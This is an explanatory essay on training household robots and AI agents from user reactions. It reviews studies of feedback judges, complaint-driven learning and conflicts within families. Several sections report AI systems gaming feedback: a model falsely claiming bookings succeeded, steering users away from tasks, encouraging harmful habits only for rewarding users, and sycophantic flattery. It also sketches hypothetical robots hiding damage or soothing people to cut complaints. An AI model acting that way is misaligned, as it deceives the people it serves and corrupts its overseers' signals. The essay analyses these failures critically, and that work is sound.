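| The agent, with the user's words | Plain-spoken | 23 | 5 after a year |
| First reader | Plain-spoken | 40 | Not tested |
| Second reader | Often polite or vague | 23 | Not tested |
| Third reader | Often polite or vague | 45 | 15 after 60 days |

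The second reader's average combines two very different outcomes. Two of its five runs reached 55 and 57, while the other three fell to between 0 and 3 after one night and never recovered. In one of those three, the agent bought nothing for a customer who wanted loafers. The customer thanked it warmly for trying and left, and the reader gave the exchange the top score with 92% confidence. Each of the three agents trained on one to three such failures that night.

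The third reader first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result, and abstains if it isn't. On recorded reactions, it misclassified 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups as successes, compared with 15.8% for the second reader. Four of its five runs did well for two weeks, but the fifth collapsed after the agent learned from one polite give-up on the first night.

The gains in the four good runs then faded, although at most 10% of the attempts the agents learned from were failures. The agents were learning from only about two attempts a day, compared with 20 or more when the judge knew the outcome. Kongsilp does not settle on a cause, because some earlier runs had kept their gains for two weeks while learning from even fewer attempts.

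In another experiment, customer service agents dealt with simulated customers who couldn't see the database that showed whether the job was done. One customer asked an agent to cancel all their flights and thanked it even though it had failed to do so. The third reader correctly judged that the customer was satisfied, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures. After retraining, the larger of the two models completed 4% of its test tasks, down from 23%. Its score fell to 13% even when the judge knew the true outcome. Most of those lessons came from airline jobs, where the model succeeded most often, and it got worse at other work.

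The quality of the lessons depends on how good the agent already is. Suppose it succeeds at a share $s$ of its jobs, and the reader accepts a share $a$ of the successes and $b$ of the failures. Then

$$\text{share of lessons that are failures} = \frac{(1-s)\,b}{(1-s)\,b + s\,a}.$$

Before any training, the reader accepted 50% of successes and 6% of failures in retail jobs. At those rates, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time takes about 1% of its lessons from failures, but one that succeeds 20% of the time takes 32%. So if a bad lesson makes the agent fail more often, more of its next lessons will come from failures. In airline jobs, the reader accepted 6% of successes and 30% of failures, possibly because the agent was sometimes right to refuse the customer. At those rates, even an agent that succeeds 90% of the time would take 36% of its lessons from failures. A home robot that reminds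 a child about bedtime has the same problem, since doing its job well can annoy the child.

All the users were simulated and the models were far smaller than the best now available, so the exact figures may not hold in real homes. Both kinds of failure will probably still occur there, because people are often polite to machines that have failed them and sarcasm can sound like praise. The large model that trained the third reader accepted about half of the sarcastic remarks it had written.

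People at home also often give feedback before they can see the result of what the robot did. If the parent praises the clear counter on Tuesday evening and the robot trains on the remark that night, it will learn that moving the spices was a success, two days before the parent looks for them. Someone who complains has usually noticed a result, so complaints may be safer to train on than thanks.

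As with silence, the robot could wait to count praise until the parent has had a chance to notice the result. Kongsilp suggests learning from what people do, such as returning a purchase or cancelling a booking. In the kitchen, the robot could look for jars that someone has moved back to the counter. It could also test each night's adapter on a fixed set of chores and return to the previous one if the score fell. This test might have saved most of the runs that a single bad night ruined.

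### Training on the words of a complaint

Most of these methods reduce a reaction to a rating of good or bad, which discards what the person said was wrong. Other methods train on the person's words.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) turns a complaint into a separate signal for each word of the model's answer. In its example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only yes or no. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects. For each word $y_i$ in the answer, the method compares how probable the word was with and without the objection, $o$, in view:

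$$\log \pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i}) - \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Here $x$ is the request and $y_{<i}$ is the answer up to that word. Suppose the objection raises the probability of "YES" from 0.6 to 0.7 and lowers that of "water" from 0.5 to 0.01. The signals are about +0.15 and −3.9, so the training leaves "YES" alone and discourages the rest. This credit assignment within a sentence doesn't depend on which word came last. A robot could apply the same comparison to the steps of a plan, but it would blame the wrong step if it misunderstood the complaint.

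In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026), a model answers, receives a critique and answers again, and is then trained to give the second answer straight away. This works for arithmetic mistakes, which are wrong for everyone, but training on a complaint about taste would turn one person's preference into a rule for everyone, as in the vegan pasta example.

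Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, keep the feedback attached to the answer as a label. Their model learns which answers go with which remarks:

$$\pi(\text{answer} \mid \text{request}, \text{remark}) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{answer} \mid \text{request})\; P(\text{remark} \mid \text{request}, \text{answer})$$

$\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training. To get a good answer from the trained model, the user adds the praise they hope to give, such as "correct and clear", and the model produces an answer likely to earn it. The model also learns from bad answers, as examples of what draws complaints. On one set of maths problems, the trained model was right 68.5% of the time when asked for an answer that would earn praise, and 17.1% when asked for one that would draw harsh criticism.

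After a second stage, in which the model practised earning praise, it averaged 38.7% on five maths tests, compared with 38.4% for a standard method that trained on scores from the same source of feedback. In a separate comparison, accuracy fell from 35.3% to 32.8% when casual remarks like those a user might make replaced expert-style critiques. But a language model wrote all the feedback and commented on every answer immediately.

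When the model practised earning praise for being concise, its answers grew shorter and the training became unstable. Luo and colleagues think that short answers earned approval, which made later answers shorter still. A robot that practised earning praise such as "the kitchen looks so clear" could similarly put more away each week, eventually including things people want left out, such as the kettle.

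Tayal and colleagues warn that a model trained on full critiques may learn to follow them even when they are wrong. Without some check, a household robot would learn as readily from a teenager who says the bathroom doesn't need cleaning as from a parent who says it does.

### Different updates for different remarks

One remark can contain several lessons with different scopes. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents SLIFT, a system that splits feedback into parts and decides what each part may change. It compares each part, $c$, with the original task, $x$. Let $V(x)$ be the set of all answers that fully satisfy the task, and $V(x;c)$ the set of those that also follow $c$.

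| Type | Test | Kitchen example, after "Put the spices away" | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix | $V(x;c) = V(x)$ | "You left a jar on the floor" | The model's default behaviour |
| Refinement | $V(x;c)$ is smaller than $V(x)$ but not empty | "I like the labels facing forwards" | An optional second step |
| Neither | No clear, compatible request | "This kitchen is a joke" | Nothing |

A complaint about a jar on the floor can be used to change the robot's default behavior, because that is a failure in any home. There is less reason to change the default after a complaint that labels don't face forwards, since facing them forwards is only one acceptable way to do the job.

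SLIFT trains one adapter on the fixes by comparing how the model behaves with and without access to them. A penalty keeps the adapter's behaviour close to the original model's. A second adapter takes the task and the finished answer as input, and either leaves the answer unchanged or suggests a refinement.

When the researchers applied this to real chat feedback, only about a fifth of the parts were fixes. More than 40% were refinements, and most of the rest gave the model nothing reliable to learn. In a separate check, 50.4% of the real tasks had fully usable feedback, compared with 97.0% of the tasks with simulated users. Methods that work well with simulated users may therefore do much worse in real homes.

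With simulated feedback, SLIFT raised one model's average score on new requests from 49.2 to 55.9 and another's from 49.8 to 53.2. With real feedback, the second model followed instructions correctly about 3.8 percentage points more often, but a separate model rated its answers above the original replies only about 1 point more often. Four memory systems scored lower than the first model without any memory. But the test used new requests, so it may have favoured general lessons over knowledge of one person.

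Li and colleagues report the most useful result on overcorrection. When they left out training examples where the second adapter should leave an answer alone, the share of instructions the model followed correctly fell from 69.7% to 57.6%. C3PO's examples of where feedback stops applying served a similar purpose.

SLIFT would probably learn nothing from "I can't find anything", because the remark doesn't name a specific property of a well-organised cupboard. That is safer than guessing, but it doesn't help the parent. The second adapter also has no way to identify the person it is serving. It might learn that people who ask for tidy spices often like the labels to face forwards, but not that this parent does and the other adult doesn't care. A maker could train every robot it sells not to leave jars on the floor, but where this parent keeps the cumin still belongs in a note.

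## Do fewer complaints mean a better-served household?

Suppose the family complained to the robot six times in March and three times in June. Its maker could easily take this as progress and train the robot to bring the number down further. But the number of complaints depends on how much the robot does, how often it gets things wrong and how often people tell it so:

$$\text{complaints} = \text{jobs} \times \text{error rate} \times q$$

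As before, $q$ is the probability that an error draws a complaint the robot can detect. The count alone can't show which of the three has changed, as these invented monthly figures illustrate:

| What changed | Jobs | Errors | $q$ | Jobs done well | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 200 | 20 | 30% | 180 | 6 |
| The robot halves its error rate | 200 | 10 | 30% | 190 | 3 |
| The robot does half as much | 100 | 10 | 30% | 90 | 3 |
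| People notice fewer errors, or mention fewer | 200 | 20 | 15% | 180 | 3 |
| The robot halves its error rate, and people see that complaining works | 200 | 10 | 80% | 190 | 8 |

The household in the last row is as well served as any in the table, and it complains the most.

When someone complains that a robot moved the spice jars, the robot can fix the problem by putting them back and asking before it moves anything similar. It could also reduce complaints by no longer tidying the kitchen, but then a parent would be wiping the counters at nine in the evening. The robot might never receive a complaint about this, because people tend not to mention what a machine fails to do.

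A robot trained on complaints could also learn to hide its errors without intending to deceive anyone. Suppose the robot chips a mug and happens to put it at the back of the shelf with the chip facing the wall. Nobody complains, so the training makes the robot more likely to do the same with the next chipped mug.

Soothing people can reduce complaints faster. When the parent says, "I can't find anything," the robot could reply that it has been a long day and that the parent does so much for everyone. The parent calms down and orders a takeaway, but the jars stay in the cupboard. Sympathy is fine when the robot also fixes the problem, but here it only lowers $q$.

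Finally, the robot could teach people that complaining is useless. If it answers every complaint with four questions and puts the jars back in the cupboard the next day, the parent will soon fetch them every evening without complaining. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe something similar between two people in *You Can't Just Automate It*, a study based on interviews with 21 Taiwanese families about energy use at home. One husband capped the water heater at 42°C to avoid waste. In winter his wife raised it to 50°C, and he turned it back down. She eventually gave in and now adjusts the temperature herself before she showers, so an agent that counted their arguments would have recorded an improvement.

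A maker could measure service better by having the robot ask about randomly chosen jobs, because the result would depend less on who feels like complaining. But ten questions a month is already a lot for a family, and ten jobs is a small sample. If 10% of jobs go wrong, there is a 35% chance that all ten chosen jobs went well.

### What models learn from pleasing users

These shortcuts have already appeared in software. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users wanted to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error they couldn't see. Users tended to react badly when the model told them about it.

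The model learned three ways to get around the booking error. It hid the error by saying that the booking had gone through, or by continuing to ask for details as if it had never tried to book. In other cases, it avoided the task by casting doubt on the trip, for example by mentioning the weather in New York.

In another setting, users talked about harmful habits such as drug use. Even when only 2% of them rewarded the model for encouraging the habit, it learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. A household robot could similarly learn to lie about having fed the cat to a trusting child, but not to a parent who checks the bowl.

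Williams and colleagues then used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying but learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to spot. By analogy, a robot trained not to claim falsely that it cleaned the oven might learn to ask whether the oven really needs cleaning today. Adding ordinary safety training data didn't help much either, even when it made up 75% of the total. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often showed no change in the trained models.

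All the users in these experiments were simulated, though, and the researchers designed them to reward bad behaviour. The results are good evidence of what this kind of training can teach a model, but they don't show how often a model would learn bad behaviour in real homes.

OpenAI had a milder version of this problem with real users. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

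Before the release, OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but its release process had no specific test for flattery, and the company went with the users' reactions. It began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the problem, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

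Because OpenAI had changed several things at once, it's hard to say how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company still regards a thumbs-down as a useful sign that something has gone wrong. A household robot can likewise investigate each complaint without aiming to reduce the total.

A model can also get worse without learning to mislead anyone. This happened to Kongsilp's simulated shopping agents after they were trained on thanks from customers they had failed to help.

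### Asking after the consequences are known

A robot gains less from soothing people if they judge its work after they have seen how it turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose training models on this kind of judgement. They distinguish between the value that a person expects after talking to an AI and the value that a separate forecast would give. In simplified form:

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}\,[U(s)], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\,[U(s)]$$

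Here $s$ is a possible state of the world and $U(s)$ is how well things go for the person in it. The person's beliefs after the conversation are $b$, and the AI can influence them. The forecast, $P$, comes from a model of the world without access to what the AI said.

Suppose the robot tells the parent that the new spice cupboard will be easier to use. Finding the spices easily is worth 10 points to the parent, and struggling to find them is worth −10. If the robot's praise leaves the parent 90% sure that the cupboard will work, the parent will value the move at 8. A forecast based on how the family cooks might put the chance at 40%, which makes the move worth −2. More enthusiastic praise could raise the parent's figure to 10, but the forecast would stay at −2. The forecast may also be wrong, but the robot can't raise its score by persuading the parent.

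To train a chatbot this way, Liang and colleagues have a language model play the customer, so no real person has to live with bad advice. The model talks to the chatbot, decides what to buy and sees a simulated outcome before rating the service. In a simulated shop, training on immediate ratings made customers more satisfied, but the true value of their choices fell below zero. Training on ratings given after the simulated outcome raised both satisfaction and true value.

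They then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people. Each participant had to find a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn about the products only from the chatbot. Participants rated the service right after deciding whether to buy. Those who had bought something then learned whether it had the feature, and they could return it. Everyone then rated the service again.

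| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the choice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

The true value is 0 for buying nothing, −1 for a product without the feature, and up to 1 for the cheapest product that has it. The chatbots' first ratings were almost identical, so a maker who relied on those ratings alone would have had no reason to prefer the chatbot that served people much better.

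This is strong evidence for waiting, but waiting had almost no downside in the study because participants learned the outcome moments later and had only one decision to judge. If the parent cooks with spices on 30% of evenings, the chance that they have tried the new cupboard is 30% after one evening, 66% after three and 92% after a week. By then, a robot that does ten jobs a day has done 70 of them, and the parent may be judging the whole week by its worst evening. Waiting makes the parent's opinion better informed, but it also makes it harder for the robot to work out which jobs the opinion is about.

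The robot can avoid much of this trouble by asking after a particular event instead of on a set date. Once it has seen the parent cook from the new cupboard, it could ask, "Did the spice cupboard work for you?" Because the question mentions the cupboard, the robot doesn't have to guess which of its actions the answer is about. But asking still interrupts the parent, so the robot should do it only for changes that matter.

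Some consequences also appear too late for feedback to be useful. If the robot recycles the washing machine's guarantee and the machine breaks down two years later, the family's complaint will come too late to save the guarantee. The robot should forecast the consequences of actions like this before taking them. Liang and colleagues accept that a simple simulation may not capture long, complicated chains of cause and effect, and a forecast is also limited by what the robot knows about the family.

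### Whose complaints reach the robot?

Better timing doesn't help when two people want different things. Suppose the parent wants the jars on the counter, but the other adult needs the space for packed lunches. The parent complains on 60% of the days when the jars are hidden, and the other adult on 10% of the days when they are in the way.

If the robot always gives in to the latest complaint, it will leave the jars out for ten days on average before the other adult objects, then hide them for less than two days before the parent does. The share of days when the parent gets their way is

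$$\frac{q_{\text{parent}}}{q_{\text{parent}} + q_{\text{other}}} = \frac{0.6}{0.6 + 0.1} = 86\%.$$

This formula leaves out how much each adult minds. The parent would still get their way 86% of the time if they lost five minutes a day to hidden jars and the other adult lost 20 to jars on the counter. A robot with a single profile for the whole household might also misclassify the disagreement as preference drift, because the complaints would seem to come from one person who keeps changing their mind.

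A robot may also hear some people better than others. In one of the Taiwanese families, a Google Home assistant understood the eight-year-old son most reliably and his mother least, so she asked him to repeat her commands. In another, a woman could change the air-conditioning schedule only on her husband's phone. Koshy, Park and colleagues (2021), in *We Just Use What They Give Us*, distinguish "pilot users", who introduce new functions to a smart home, from "passenger users", who are everyone else. They note that those who configure the devices often end up with more control. Geeng and Roesner (2019), in *Who's In Control?*, studied how people share control of such homes and, according to Apthorpe, Emami-Naeini and colleagues (2020) in *You, Me, and IoT*, traced many of the tensions to differences in power, technical skill and interest. If the most technical person in a family gives the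 robot its first instructions, the others will have to complain to get an equal say.

Diaries about thermostats suggest how much a device can miss. For *Thermostat wars?*, Sintov, White and Walpole (2019) surveyed 112 people in Columbus, Ohio, every evening for two weeks in autumn, asking whether anyone had adjusted the thermostat and what people in the household had said to each other about the temperature. The diaries covered 1,568 household-days, and people discussed the temperature on 243 of them. On 55 of those days they agreed from the start, on 58 they disagreed and reached a compromise, and on 31 they were still in conflict at the end. Most of the other replies were too vague to classify.

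People were more likely to adjust the thermostat on days when they agreed or compromised. On days with a conflict, the odds of an adjustment were about three-quarters lower, after accounting for whether anyone was uncomfortable. A thermostat that learns only from these adjustments would therefore get most of its data from households that had agreed or compromised, and little from those where someone was still unhappy.

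Over the two weeks, women in the study reported being uncomfortable on an average of 0.77 days, compared with 0.21 for men, and they were less likely to report agreements and compromises. Sintov and colleagues take this as a sign that home temperatures tend to suit men better. The evidence is somewhat limited because only one person reported from each home, most were well off, and the study covered only 31 conflicts. The diaries also don't show who started a discussion or who got their way.

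### What can the robot do about a disagreement?

Keeping a separate profile for each person is often enough. If the other adult makes the lunches in the morning and the parent cooks in the evening, the robot can put the jars out before dinner and clear them away afterwards. Similarly, a Taiwanese mother whose two sons shared an air conditioner gave the one who felt the heat a thin blanket and a fan, and the one who felt the cold a blanket that was thick even in summer.

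PAHF, the framework for agents that ask questions and learn from corrections, keeps a separate memory for each user. However, Liang and colleagues tested it with one user at a time, so their tests didn't include conflicts between users' preferences. Separate profiles also depend on recognising who is speaking, and they can't resolve disagreements over shared settings such as a room's temperature.

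The household could set a rule for things that people have to share. One mother in Hong and colleagues' study asked of a shared device, "who should it listen to?" and thought the family first had to agree on matters such as a comfortable temperature. With a rule, everyone knows what to expect, and the robot doesn't have to work out whose comfort matters more. But the same mother laughed at the idea of a family meeting about saving energy. In practice, the person who configures the device may write the rule, and the rule can last long after it has stopped suiting everyone else.

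Hong and colleagues suggest that a device could show whose comfort a setting serves, who changed it and why, and that the household should have to reconfirm its defaults periodically. The parent might then see, "Counter kept clear for packed lunches. Still right?" They haven't tested this. A record of who changed what could also make people feel watched, and Apthorpe and colleagues found that monitoring by devices already caused mistrust between people who live together. More elaborate controls may also go unused. Apthorpe and colleagues report that Zeng and Roesner (2019), in *Understanding and Improving Security and Privacy in Multi-User Smart Homes*, found that people wanted some limits on who could control what, but that trust, respect and convenience discouraged them from using such limits.

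The robot could instead weigh complaints by their impact. It would first divide each person's number of complaints by their $q$, to correct for how readily they complain. On the figures above, each adult is unhappy every day that the robot does what the other wants. The robot would then multiply these corrected counts by the time lost, five minutes for the parent and 20 for the other adult, and so would keep the counter clear.

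This protects quiet people, but the correction is risky. Each complaint from the other adult now counts as ten, while each one from the parent counts as fewer than two. If the robot mistakes the other adult's remark about a messy kitchen for a complaint about the jars, it will overcorrect far more than if it had misread the parent in the same way. The robot also has to estimate how much each problem affects people, and those who know that bigger problems get priority have even more reason to exaggerate.

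Sintov and colleagues suggest letting everyone tell a heating system what temperature they prefer and whether they feel comfortable, so that the system can look for the best overall setting. Earlier simulations and trials with fewer than ten people suggest that this is feasible. But the best average isn't always a good answer. For example, the husband might find water at 46°C wasteful, while his wife finds it cold.

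Weighing by impact works best when the difference is obvious. One family in Taiwan left the stairs lit at night when the grandmother stayed, so she could move around safely. A robot should do the same even if someone else complains about the electricity every morning.

When the difference isn't obvious, the robot can ask the two adults to settle the dispute: "One of you wants the jars out and the other wants the counter clear. Which should I do?" They may know things it doesn't, such as that the packed lunches will stop when term ends. Hong and colleagues argue that disagreement can help a family question and revise its arrangements. In their study, children told their parents off for wasting energy, and one noticed that her father had left a pan over a low flame all night.

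But some families want a robot so that they can argue less. Xu and colleagues found that parents valued their reminder robot as a neutral messenger that took over some of the nagging. One boy in Taiwan thought a robot would give reminders more effectively than his mother, "because it is not a person". A robot that reported every disagreement would return some of that work to the parents.

Handing a dispute back to the adults can also favor one side. If people are less likely to change a setting on days when they are in conflict, the current arrangement tends to stay in place, which benefits whoever chose it. The robot could alternate between the two arrangements until the adults decide, so that neither side gains from delay.

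A household assistant also has to be careful about revealing who complained. Apthorpe and colleagues cite reports of abusers who use connected devices to control the people they live with. Passing on a complaint in such a home could put someone in danger, and leaving out the name won't help much when only two adults live there.
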